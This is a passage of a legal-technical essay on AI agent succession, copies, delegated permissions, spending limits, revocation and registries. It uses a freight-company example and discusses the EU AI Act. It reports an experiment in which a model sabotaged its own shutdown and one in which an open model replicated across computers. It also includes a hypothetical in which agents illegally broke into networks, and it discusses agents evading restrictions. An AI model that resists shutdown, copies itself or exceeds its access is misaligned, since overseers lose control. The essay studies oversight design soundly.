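The main objection to relying on these signs is that ordinary delegation shows many of them. Every subagent is a kind of insider, its parent keeps control, and the two share a purpose. An agent whose first attempt fails may start a subagent seconds later to try another method. The user often sees only a summary, which can look like secrecy. A subagent may also lack a restriction simply because its parent learned of it in a conversation that the subagent never received.

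A test for evasion can flag many more innocent agents than evasive ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that companies start 1,000 agents soon after restrictions on earlier ones, and ten of these are attempts at evasion. A test that flags every agent started within a day of a restriction and with the same purpose as the restricted agent might catch all ten, but also 390 innocent agents. Only 2.5% of the flagged agents would be evasions.

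Selective loss is a more useful sign: the new agent received everything valuable from the old one except the restriction. If that were true of nine of the ten evasions and 21 of the other agents, 30% of the agents it identified would be evasions. That is enough to justify asking questions, though not enough to accuse anyone. Three further facts would help to answer them:

- *Use.* Did the new agent do what the old one was forbidden to do? A subagent that lacks a ban on paying a supplier, but has no means of paying anyone, has evaded nothing.
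- *An independent reason.* Would the deployer have created the agent anyway? A plan that predates the restriction is good evidence, and so is a habit of using the same number of subagents for similar jobs.
- *Disclosure.* Did the deployer tell whoever had imposed the restriction about the new agent?

The deployer has most of this evidence, so it would be reasonable to make the deployer explain a selective loss. Courts should be careful about creating this rule themselves, because the model act requires the creditor to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and the Uniform Law Commission warns judges against presumptions that reverse this burden. A legislature could adopt the rule for AI agents, or an insurer could write it into a policy.

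### Agent D starts the day after the ban

If the freight company barred agent A from dealing with a supplier only for its own benefit, it could drop the ban the next day without cheating anyone. So suppose the company also promised its insurer that A would not do so, in return for continued cover against payment errors. It imposes the ban on 3 March and replaces A with D on 4 March. On 6 March D sends $30,000 meant for the supplier to the wrong account, and the company claims on its insurance.

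| Sign | What happened | How much it suggests evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | The freight company runs both agents | Hardly at all, since this is true of most replacements |
| Transfer of nearly everything | D received A's memory, credentials and customers | Very little on its own |
| Timing | D started one day after the ban | Somewhat, but it could be a coincidence |
| Selective loss | The ban stayed behind in A's settings | Quite strongly, because everything else moved |
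| Secrecy | Nobody told the insurer about D | Strongly if the policy required notice |
| Use | D dealt with the barred supplier within two days | Strongly, if D had other suppliers to choose from |

These signs justify an investigation, but the answer could still depend on why D was created. Perhaps the company ordered D in January, tested it in February and had long planned to start it on 4 March. The ban might have disappeared because an engineer copied A's memory and forgot its settings. Or perhaps nobody had mentioned a replacement until the afternoon of 3 March, when the purchasing manager wrote that the company needed the supplier's tyres by the weekend and that a new agent "wouldn't have the block".

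The ban should apply to D in both versions, because the insurer agreed to cover a buying agent that stayed away from this supplier. Whether the insurer must pay the $30,000 depends on the policy's wording. The manager's message might entitle the insurer to cancel the policy, while a forgotten setting would more naturally lead to a correction and a warning.

If agent A had started D overnight on its own initiative, there would be no such message. The ban should still apply to D. Any blame would depend on whether the company had let A create its own replacement, what goals it had given A, and whether it had ignored warnings in A's logs.

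## Copies, splits and new versions: which agent is the successor?

Suppose agent A had started two identical agents overnight instead of one, each with A's full memory, and had then stopped. The freight company would have to decide whether A's ban, open orders and reputation passed to one of them, both or neither. Company law gives little guidance because a company can split but can't duplicate itself. When it splits, each truck and each dollar goes to one of the resulting companies.

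### Counting the agents on a home network

Arbel and colleagues use an invented story set in 2030 to explain why AI agents are hard to count. A householder lets an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, some of which consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model. Meanwhile, a group of small, cheap agents based on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, examines the router and nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them all. After 20 minutes it reports that the connection can improve by 60%.

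Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been entering default passwords to use other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. An AI agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes, but nobody admits to running that agent. The Qwen agents, which had consulted an outside mapping service, no longer exist.

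The 18 Claudes might be one agent, because they began as identical copies, or 18, because each had its own task and memory. Counting by model separates the OpenAI agents from the Claudes, while counting by common purpose might make the whole group a single agent. Examining the agents doesn't settle how many there are, because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

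For many purposes, the number of agents doesn't matter. The FBI wants to know who ran build 3847.20b, and could pursue that person whether the Claudes were one agent or 18.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI system's act and a responsible human *thin identity*. *Thick identity* distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals.

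Nearly every legal rule discussed so far depends on thin identity. A court can't ask whether a deployer was careless until it knows who the deployer was. The paper compares thin identity to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Some people who have done nothing wrong will still resist thin identity, because anyone who runs an AI agent risks a lawsuit and is safer if nobody can trace the agent's acts to them.

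Thick identity matters when the law is meant to influence the agent itself, for example by taking its funds in the hope that it will foresee the loss and behave better. The paper illustrates the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one and punish both.

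AI copies could resemble either pair. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but the warning may just have made the shutdown sound more serious, and newer models may behave differently.

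A regulator can often act without deciding which agent is the successor. Suppose it suspends an agent because the model misreads tariff codes. Every copy of that model has the same fault, so the regulator should suspend them all, whether or not they care about one another. It needs to know about the copies' goals only if the suspension is meant to deter.

### One agent becomes two equal copies

Sometimes people want a single heir. If a supplier offers A 100 pallets and both copies accept, the freight company may have bought 200. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, proves that a large class of rules can't choose between equal copies. The argument is short:

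1. Write a description of what happened: which agent came first, how each later agent came from it, and what each one received.
2. Suppose that swapping the two copies throughout the description leaves it unchanged. This holds for exact copies if the description stops at the moment of copying.
3. Take any rule that decides from this description alone and ignores arbitrary labels such as "copy 1" and "copy 2".
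4. The rule must give both copies the same status, because the description is the same after the swap. It can recognise both as heirs, reject both or leave both undecided.
5. If there must be exactly one heir, no rule of this kind can work.

In Shkrob's example from algebra, x² + 1 has no simpler factors among the real numbers, but among the complex numbers it splits into (x − i)(x + i), where i is a square root of −1. Swapping i and −i everywhere leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so nothing in the arithmetic singles out one of them as "the" square root of −1, and mathematicians just pick one to call i.

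The result follows almost directly from the definition of a rule that ignores labels, as Shkrob acknowledges. It is still useful to a court, because it means that no expert study of two exact copies will reveal which is the true successor, so the choice must rest on some other basis.

A fuller description might help tell the copies apart, for example if copy 1 wrote to the tyre supplier at noon and copy 2 did not. But Shkrob points out that a difference between copies doesn't by itself justify choosing one. The copies may also run on servers with different numbers, which would be a poor reason to prefer one of them. Another solution is to use a rule from outside the description, such as "the heir is the copy launched under this deployment record". People can also give up the idea of a single heir.

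It makes sense for the freight company to name the successor before making the copies. If it could choose after a loss, it would have an incentive to pick whichever copy made the company's position look better.

Only some of an agent's attributes must pass to a single successor. In Shkrob's interpretation of his own model, two copies replace an agent that has delegated authority. Only one copy can exercise that authority, but both may keep a disposition such as honesty. Likewise, if the original agent misreads invoices, both copies will misread them too, so a ban imposed for that reason should cover both.

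### Gradual changes, mergers and imitation

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) leaves only one candidate for successor, but that candidate may gradually become a different agent. Suppose the freight company fine-tunes agent A every week and tests each version on the same 1,000 invoices. Each version treats ten invoices differently from the previous one. If no invoice is affected twice, after 52 weeks the agent treats 520 of the 1,000 differently from the original.

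Each version agrees with the one before it on 99% of the invoices, so no version would ever count as a new agent under a rule that compares neighbouring versions. In Shkrob's framework, a trait likewise counts as preserved over the whole history if it has exactly one descendant after every step. If the rule instead compared each version with the original and allowed changes to at most 20% of the invoices, the version in week 21 would count as a new agent. Any such limit is arbitrary, and a company could stay within it by stopping at 19%.

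Whether to compare an agent with its previous version or with the original depends on the purpose. A ban should carry over through each small change, since otherwise a company could escape it by retraining the agent often enough. An insurer that tested the original and agreed to cover its mistakes should compare the current version with the one it tested. An agent may therefore still be banned after it has changed too much for the insurer's test to apply.

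When two agents merge, as A and W did to form M, there is only one successor. Under Shkrob's framework, both predecessors' traits count as preserved, even if we can no longer tell which predecessor a trait came from. He leaves a fuller treatment of mergers to future work.

When agents both split and merge, it can be impossible to give each old agent exactly one recognised heir, even without symmetry. In a case adapted from one of Shkrob's examples, three new agents replace three old ones, X, Y and Z. X's memory goes into new agents 1 and 2, Y's into 2 and 3, and Z's into 1 and 3. If the company recognises only agent 1, Y has no heir. If it recognises agents 1 and 2, X has two.

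The problem arises because each new agent is classed only as an heir or not an heir, and the classification doesn't specify whose heir it is. The problem disappears if the company can name agent 1 as X's heir, agent 2 as Y's and agent 3 as Z's. This is a good reason to record which agent takes over each obligation instead of declaring one agent the successor for all purposes.

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model has its own weights, so comparing weights would show nothing in common, even though the two models may give very similar answers. Shkrob treats distillation as one more step in a system's history. His framework does not address whether a given trait survives distillation, which has to be tested by experiment.

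Suppose the freight company trains a small model on 500,000 of A's old answers and runs agent D on it. Some of the answers contain wrong tariff codes, which D may have learned. The company should keep A's ban on customs declarations in place for D until tests show that D uses the right codes. Now suppose a stranger trains a model on A's public answers. The stranger has taken over none of A's accounts, customers or promises, so they should not have to pay A's suppliers. But the stranger's model may have learned the same wrong codes, and a regulator that knows this has good reason to test it too.

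### Dividing obligations among copies

When two copies replace an agent, each could bear its obligations in full, each could bear a share, or the owner could bear them. The results depend on the obligation:

| What agent A left behind | Each copy bears it in full | Each copy bears a share | The owner bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to pay $6,000 for pallets | The supplier receives $12,000, unless one payment cancels the other | Each copy pays $3,000, but half goes unpaid if someone deletes a copy | The company pays $6,000 once |
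| A ban on customs declarations, because of wrong tariff codes | Neither copy files any | Has no clear meaning. If each copy could file half of them, the errors would continue | Works if the company blocks both copies |
| A 30-day suspension | Both copies stop for 30 days | Each stops for 15 days, and if they take turns the work never stops | The company does without both copies for 30 days |
| A monthly report to a regulator | The regulator receives two overlapping reports | Each copy reports on its own work, and someone has to combine the two | The company sends one report covering both |

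Debts should stay with the owner. Dividing a debt between the copies changes nothing while one company runs both. If the freight company sold copy 2 to a rival, dividing the debt could harm the supplier, because the company would no longer owe $3,000 of it and wouldn't have had to ask. The supplier should still be able to claim the full $6,000 from the freight company, and the ordinary rules on asset sales would determine whether it could also claim from the rival.

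A ban that addresses a fault should apply in full to every copy with that fault, including any copy the company sells. Dividing a ban would also reward copying, because a company could spread a 30-day suspension across 30 copies and lose only one of them on any day. If the company later corrects copy 1 and shows that it works, the ban on copy 1 can end, but copy 2 should stay banned until it receives the same correction.

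Another problem arises if nobody can tell which copy did the damage. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not distinguish between identical twins and neither man admitted to being the father. The court ordered both to pay child support, which stopped the father from profiting from the confusion but made an innocent man pay. If one company owns both copies, it is responsible whichever copy acted. If two companies own them, holding both liable would make an innocent company pay, so it would be better to require records that show which copy acted.

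### Modified models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has to settle a similar question about when someone who changes another company's AI system becomes responsible for it. The Act puts most duties on the "provider", which is roughly the developer, and treats complete AI systems differently from the general-purpose models inside them. These duties cover matters such as testing and documentation, and don't determine who must compensate a victim.

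Under Article 25 of the Act, another company can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the law newsletter datalawgy, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency might do the last of these by taking a tool for writing job advertisements and using it to rank applicants. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the original company then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it normally has to cooperate with the new one.

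The phrase "substantial modification" is open to interpretation. It broadly means a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on it, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include a numerical test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it can use fixed thresholds, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines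 published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

A company that passes the test takes on duties only for its own modification, and the original provider may still have duties too, so the EU doesn't require a single successor. The test applies only to companies other than the original provider. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result always counts as the same model under the guidelines, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). This rule is sensible because it stops the provider from escaping its duties by calling an update a new model.

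The guidelines don't specify whether to add together the computing power used in successive rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose training the original model took 300 units of computing power and a company fine-tunes it each month with 20 units. Each round is well below the threshold of 100 units, but the total passes it in the sixth month. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total.

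They also do not specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider is, unless the company that modified the model sells it under its own name. This could be hard on the original provider, which may not know that anyone has changed its model. Orrick suggests that the provider's licence should require customers to report changes and cover any resulting fines.

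The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but seems to have left these rules unchanged. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, lists the main amendments, which took effect on 27 July, and none concerns modified systems or models. The one-third test is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act itself. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

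Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what has changed. Removing a model's safeguard can take much less fine-tuning than improving its Finnish. Computing power also doesn't help with agent D, which may run on exactly the same model as agent A and differ only in its memory, instructions and accounts.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would avoid having to count agents by giving the law something else to hold responsible. Their "algorithmic corporation" would work like this:

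1. *Human owners* form the corporation and enter it in a public register, which records who they are and gives the corporation a unique number.
2. The corporation holds *assets* in its own name, such as money, stock and computing time.
3. The owners give an *AI manager* a secret digital key. Every act in the corporation's name must carry a certificate made with that key, or the law will not treat it as the corporation's act.
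4. The manager vets its *subagents* and issues them limited certificates. One might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, while another can spend up to $100. A bank or seller can check a certificate against the register in a fraction of a second.
5. Any act with a valid certificate binds the corporation. It can't argue in its defence that a subagent exceeded its role.
6. A victim sues the corporation and collects from its assets. The owners normally lose no more than they invested, though a court could still pierce the veil or hold them liable for their own wrongdoing.

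The register provides thin identity. In the home-network story, investigators could trace the certificate on the illegal connection to a corporation and its owners, even though the agents involved had vanished.

Arbel and colleagues rely on scarce resources to establish thick identity. An AI agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If it can hold them only through a corporation, anything that drains the corporation's assets threatens the agent's goals. A manager therefore has a reason to avoid lawsuits and to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals.

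Suppose a manager is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another agent is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the other agent book the car to the airport, but would be unwise to let it buy the plane ticket. Managers that judge badly will waste their corporations' assets, and those corporations will fail. The paper predicts that, over time, the surviving corporations will each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, without anyone having to work out how many AI systems each one contains.

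The argument is plausible for an agent that expects to work for years with substantial assets. It is weaker for one whose task ends tonight, since that agent has little reason to care what its corporation owns tomorrow. Limited liability also weakens the incentive. Suppose a corporation has $20,000 and can earn $5,000 by taking a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20,000, but the corporation can lose only the $20,000 it has, so its own expected loss is $2,000, which is less than the $5,000 it would earn. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets would help. Arbel and colleagues are open to imposing more liability on owners if experience shows it is necessary.

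They acknowledge that using the corporation would also have to become compulsory eventually. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to ask for a certificate, and a seller of illegal goods would not want to see one. They would require AI agents that take significant public actions to use registered corporations, and require businesses that deal with those agents to check that they do. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that software helps to govern, which provides some of the groundwork.

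One objection is that the proposal treats AI systems too much like people, who obey the law partly because they fear punishment. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent can be deterred without feeling fear, as long as it pursues goals and changes course when its actions would set those goals back. They have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models do this. The reply seems right, although behaviour in a simulation is limited evidence of what an agent would do when it thought nobody could trace it.

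A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that a corporation would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that resources held in a corporation would be visible and a court could seize them. They also argue that a lawful way to get what it wants would make going rogue less attractive to the AI, and that other corporations that benefit from the legal order would help defend that order. This is a reasonable case for preferring visible wealth to hidden wealth, but seizure works only if someone notices in time that the AI's behavior has changed. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that corporations alone would solve the problem.

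Others may fear that AI-run corporations would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that without such corporations, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could keep AI-run corporations out of critical sectors, tax them and redistribute the money. That depends on governments staying willing and able to do so once these corporations control much of the economy.

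Owners could also undermine the scheme by withdrawing the corporation's money whenever the AI manager wanted to use it for its own purposes. The paper concedes this, but suggests that the owner of a profitable corporation might let the AI manager spend some of the money as a kind of salary.

Finally, an AI manager might form a new corporation for every risky job. According to the paper, registration and the money each corporation needs would make this expensive and get in the way of the corporation's own work. Those obstacles did not stop the taxi owners in *Walkovszky* from running ten companies at once, and an AI manager could handle the paperwork for a thousand. However, if one of these corporations moved its assets to another to avoid a claim, a court could apply the fraud exception as it does to other companies.

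## Which permissions should pass to a new agent

When a business changes hands, the new owner can inherit its obligations without inheriting its permissions. All American Beverages had to give Kenneth Baker his job back, although it was not the company that had dismissed him. But a company that buys an American radio station cannot take over the broadcast licence until the Federal Communications Commission approves. The Communications Act requires this approval even when the buyer acquires shares in the company that holds the licence, although that company's debts stay with it automatically. Similarly, Albatrans did not acquire Chase-Leavitt's customs licence along with its assets.

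A creditor would lose money if a sale cancelled a debt. A licence, by contrast, depends on a regulator's judgment of the holder, which may be wrong about the next holder. This suggests that although a new AI agent inherits the old one's restrictions by default, someone with authority should have to grant its permissions afresh. No law requires this, and some privileges can be transferred without fresh approval. For example, a firm can usually transfer its right to collect a debt without asking the debtor.

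### Reasons for the default, and its costs

One reason for the default is that people notice a missing permission much sooner than a missing restriction. If agent D can't open the fuel account, its task fails and someone complains, but nothing reveals that D was mistakenly given access to the payroll account until D misuses it. The freight company's trust in agent A may also be based on six months of correct payments, a record that D doesn't have if it runs on a different model.

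Granting permissions from scratch takes time. If agent A uses 30 supplier accounts and a manager spends ten minutes reviewing each, replacing A takes five hours. A company that replaced its agent every month would spend 60 hours a year on these reviews, and the manager would probably soon approve everything without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, and single-task permissions for high-stakes work. D could then start reading tyre prices immediately but would need approval to use the bank account.

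Another problem arises when a duty passes to D without the permission needed to perform it. D may know that A promised to pay for tyres within ten days but still be waiting for access to the bank account when the deadline passes. Temporary permission to complete A's recorded orders at the recorded prices would solve this without giving D all of A's permissions.

### Credentials that an agent can only narrow

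An agent that shares its password with a subagent gives it access to everything the password opens. A better kind of credential, such as the macaroon, introduced in 2014, lets its holder add conditions but not remove them. Each new condition produces a new cryptographic seal, calculated from the condition and the previous seal, which nobody can feasibly recover. If an agent adds "tyres only" and passes the credential on, the subagent can add "approved suppliers only" but can't delete "tyres only". Tomašev and colleagues propose credentials of this kind for AI agents, such as one that gives read-only access to a single project folder in Google Drive.

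The rule behind such credentials is a relation between sets. If P(X) is the set of things that agent X may do, then

P(child) ⊆ P(parent),

meaning that everything the child may do is something its parent may do. If A may buy tyres, buy fuel and read delivery schedules, its subagent may have any or all of those permissions but may not file customs declarations. Because the rule applies at every handoff, no later descendant can have a permission that A lacked.

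Under the rules in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), when one agent calls another that already has its own permissions, the restrictions on both apply. For that call, the second agent may use only the tools that both agents have, and an action needs human approval if either agent would need it. In the paper's evaluation, a system built on these rules intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy and completed 86.9% of its tasks.

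The system also needs a way to respond when an agent requests too many permissions. *L3M* (2026) describes software that refuses such a request instead of granting part of it. That seems right, because a subagent with half the permissions it needs might order goods that it can't pay for.

Checking whether the rule has been followed can be difficult. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that software has to determine that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". An engineer can define which permissions are narrower within one company, but this is harder between companies because, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, online services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, permission to "manage orders" might include cancelling them at one supplier but not at another.

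A strict subset rule also means that if a subagent needs a tariff database that A never uses, the company must first give A access to it. An agent that coordinates many others would then hold all their permissions, even though it may also read messages from strangers who want to trick it. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the subagent instead gets the extra permission from an independent authority, as a new grant. This keeps A's own access small, provided the authority checks the request properly and doesn't just take A's word for it.

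Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may use and which it may grant to other agents, because an agent that pays invoices well may be a poor judge of which others to trust with payments.

### Why spending limits need a rule on sums

The subset rule doesn't protect a spending limit, because agents use money up. If agent A has a limit of $50,000 a month and gives the same limit to each of its five subagents, all five credentials comply with the rule, yet the subagents can spend a total of $250,000 a month. The same problem affects anything else agents can use up, such as paid database searches.

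Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a rule on sums:

b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where B is what remains of the parent's limit, b₀ is the amount the parent keeps, and the other terms are its children's shares. A could keep $10,000 and give each of five subagents $8,000. If the tyre subagent created two helpers, all three would have to share its $8,000, so the total would still be at most $50,000. The system must check the balance and reserve each share in a single step. Otherwise two subagents that start at the same moment might both find the same $8,000 available and take it.

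Splitting a budget can leave money in the wrong place. The fuel subagent may finish with $5,000 unspent while the tyre subagent is $1,000 short. In *L3M*, a parent lends part of its budget to a child and gets it back when the child retires. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much confidential data a family of agents can extract, instead has every descendant draw on a single shared account, so creating more agents doesn't raise the limit.

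A shared account wastes less but has to be reachable whenever an agent wants to spend. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that agents that lose contact with one another can't all keep spending from an undivided sum without risking an overspend. An agent that must keep working during a network failure therefore needs its own share in advance.

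Returning unspent money can also break the limit. In an example adapted from Zhu and Wang, the tyre and pallet subagents each have $25,000:

1. The pallet subagent pays a $25,000 bill.
2. The tyre subagent sends a $25,000 payment, but the confirmation gets lost.
3. The system assumes that the payment failed and returns the $25,000 to A.
4. A gives the money to the pallet subagent, which spends it.
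5. The tyre payment goes through after all, and the total is $75,000.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the $25,000 set aside until there is reliable proof of what happened. If nobody ever finds out, that part of the budget stays unused, which can be inconvenient but is usually better than paying out money the company never authorised. Overspending by agents is already a practical problem. Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in working systems, though these may not all have had this cause.

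A spending limit does not prevent harm that costs the agent no money, such as deleting a customer database. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also proposes limits on things such as the number of irreversible actions and the sensitivity of the data involved. These limits can only fall as one agent delegates to another.

### Expiry, depth and number

A subagent's credential should expire no later than its parent's, and usually much sooner. A subagent that compares fuel prices may need access for only an hour, even if A's credential lasts all month.

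Limiting the number of layers of subagents also helps, but it doesn't limit the number of subagents very well. A can have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants if every agent may create five others and three layers are allowed below A. If each may create 20, the total is 8,420. The company therefore needs to limit the total as well.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, allows up to five levels and requires a human to sign a certificate for each new subagent. That would limit the number of subagents, but it would be impractical for an agent that starts 50 in an afternoon. Approving a batch in advance, with a fixed number, budget and expiry time, seems a better compromise for routine work.

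### Revocation that reaches every descendant

If the freight company discovers that A is making false payments, it needs to stop A's subagents too, including any it doesn't know about. *AGENTCAP* (2026) does this by checking the whole delegation chain, from the newest credential back to the original, each time an agent uses a credential. At each handoff, the check confirms that the signature is genuine, that the permissions did not grow and that nobody has revoked the credential. Revoking A's credential therefore invalidates every credential that came from it.

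This works only if whoever makes the check knows about the revocation. Blycha and colleagues note that a business that has not heard can keep relying on a credential until it expires. If credentials last an hour, A might be able to use its credential for almost another hour. Five-minute credentials would reduce that to at most five minutes, but every agent would have to renew its credential 12 times an hour. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived credentials and a live check for high-risk actions.

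Revoking a credential doesn't stop a program or undo a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents can keep running unseen after someone has terminated their parent, so the signal to stop must reach them too. Revocation can interrupt useful work. If the company revokes A's credential on the day D takes over, A's subagents may lose access halfway through paying a bill. Before revoking it, the company should let them finish or give them new credentials under D.

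The law adds a further delay because, as Blycha and colleagues explain, revoking an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. Suppose the company revokes A's credential at noon, and a supplier that has dealt with A for months accepts a $6,000 order at 12:05. By analogy with the rules for human agents, the company may have to pay if the supplier had no notice of the revocation. A contract can provide that listing a revocation in an agreed register counts as notice. For suppliers without such a contract, Blycha and colleagues think this would require legislation.

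### What current tools can prove

The most widely used tool for delegating access is OAuth, the standard that lets a person connect an app to an online account without giving the app a password. *AI Identity* describes an extension called token exchange. With it, an agent can present its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token naming the user and the agent separately.

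Token exchange can also record a longer chain. *HDP* (2026) notes that the standard allows one actor's name to sit inside another's, showing who passed authority to whom, so *AIP* (2026) goes too far in stating that the new token has no record of the original chain. However, the standard doesn't require servers to include this history. It treats the earlier names as information only, and a service that receives the token must base its decision on the current actor.

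Token exchange does not guarantee that permissions shrink along a chain of agents. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent can request and receive wider access than an earlier agent in the chain had. The authorisation server can refuse the request, but whether it does depends on its own policy.

Verifiable credentials are more portable. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as signed digital claims that one party issues, another holds and a third checks. The freight company could sign a claim that A may buy tyres, and a supplier could check it without calling the company. Such credentials often use decentralised identifiers. An agent or person controls such an identifier with a private cryptographic key and doesn't need an account from a central provider.

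The table compares these with three protocols made for AI agents, as of late 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, A2A connects them to one another, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles purchases.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Which user and agent the server recognised, and what access it gave | Whether access narrowed at each handoff, unless the server enforces this |
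| Verifiable credential | That a particular issuer signed the claim and nobody has altered it | Whether the issuer had the right to grant that authority, and whether the agent has changed since |
| MCP | That the agent holds a valid token for the tool | How authority passes from a person to one agent and then to another |
| A2A agent card | If signed, that the holder of a certain key issued the card and nobody has altered it | What the agent may do, as opposed to what it can do, and whether its authority has ended |
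| AP2 | That a user signed an instruction to pay | Whether the goods or work were satisfactory, and whether the user could bind the company |

Blycha and colleagues consider AP2 the closest of these to a chain of authority that leads back to a human. However, even a perfect signature doesn't settle who is legally responsible. If an employee sets up agent A with a personal account and uses it to buy tyres for work, the signature identifies the employee's key, but a court would still have to decide whether the employee was buying for the freight company.

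A valid credential also doesn't prove that anyone wanted a particular purchase. If a dishonest supplier's message tricks A into placing an order, A's credential is still valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking, at each important action, that the person or company behind the agent has approved it, since an instruction from another agent isn't enough.

Ramil and colleagues would tie an agent's identity to its key, a responsible human, a digital fingerprint of its model and measurements of its behaviour. If D ran on a different model from A, it could not pass as A merely by presenting A's key. This would help guard against secret replacement, but a fingerprint of the model alone would miss a successor with the same model and a different memory.

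### Replication under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues' November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would connect technical permissions to legal responsibility. A public or accredited registry would link each AI agent to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents would set the agent's authority, and a software checkpoint would compare each significant action with those documents before the agent could take it.

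The proposal applies the same rules to copies and subagents:

- *Registration at creation.* A new agent gets its own entry in the registry, under the entry of the agent that created it, before it can act.
- *Inherited documents.* The deployer decides in advance which legal documents the new agent inherits.
- *Ceilings.* The new agent can't have more authority than its creator. The deployer also sets its spending limit, its expiry date and overall limits for the whole group.
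- *Limits on replication.* The deployer decides how many agents another agent may create, to what depth, for what purpose, and on which models and computers they may run.
- *Refusal.* The creator's checkpoint won't pass on requests from an unregistered agent, and other participating businesses won't deal with one.

Suppose the freight company allows A to create five subagents, each with $8,000 and a credential that lasts one day. A's checkpoint would block a sixth. If A started one anyway, a participating tyre supplier would find no registry entry for it and would reject its order. The supplier's refusal matters because revoking A's credential would not stop the sixth subagent, which never had a credential derived from A's.

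A business could refuse unregistered agents without waiting for others to do the same. But a platform could use such a rule to exclude agents that compete with its own services. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, an agent that meets published safety requirements could not be refused merely because it is automated. A registry would need a similar safeguard, or large developers might control whether their smaller rivals could do business.

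Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture can't stop someone from copying an open-weight model, which anyone can download, onto hardware outside the system. They cite an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the result doesn't show how well the model would spread across protected networks. Each generation of copies left notes for the next, and later generations were better at getting the model running on new hardware.

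The architecture would make it harder for such a copy to buy computing power or sell its work to participating businesses. It would do little to stop a copy that used stolen computers and dealt only with businesses that didn't check. Its effect therefore depends on how many agents and businesses take part. Even inside a participating company, a subagent started with incompatible software would have no credential from its parent, and only the refusal rule would restrain it. Blycha and colleagues describe the protections as design claims, and a simulation to measure their effect is still under way.

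### What agents A, C and D should hold

In the freight example, A gives its successor D all its credentials. Under the default proposed here, D should have new ones. If D used A's credentials, the records would show A making D's payments, and the company couldn't cut off A without stopping D too. The subagents and agent C should also have their own credentials, with different permissions:

| What agent A has | Each of A's five subagents | Hired agent C | Successor agent D |
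|---|---|---|---|
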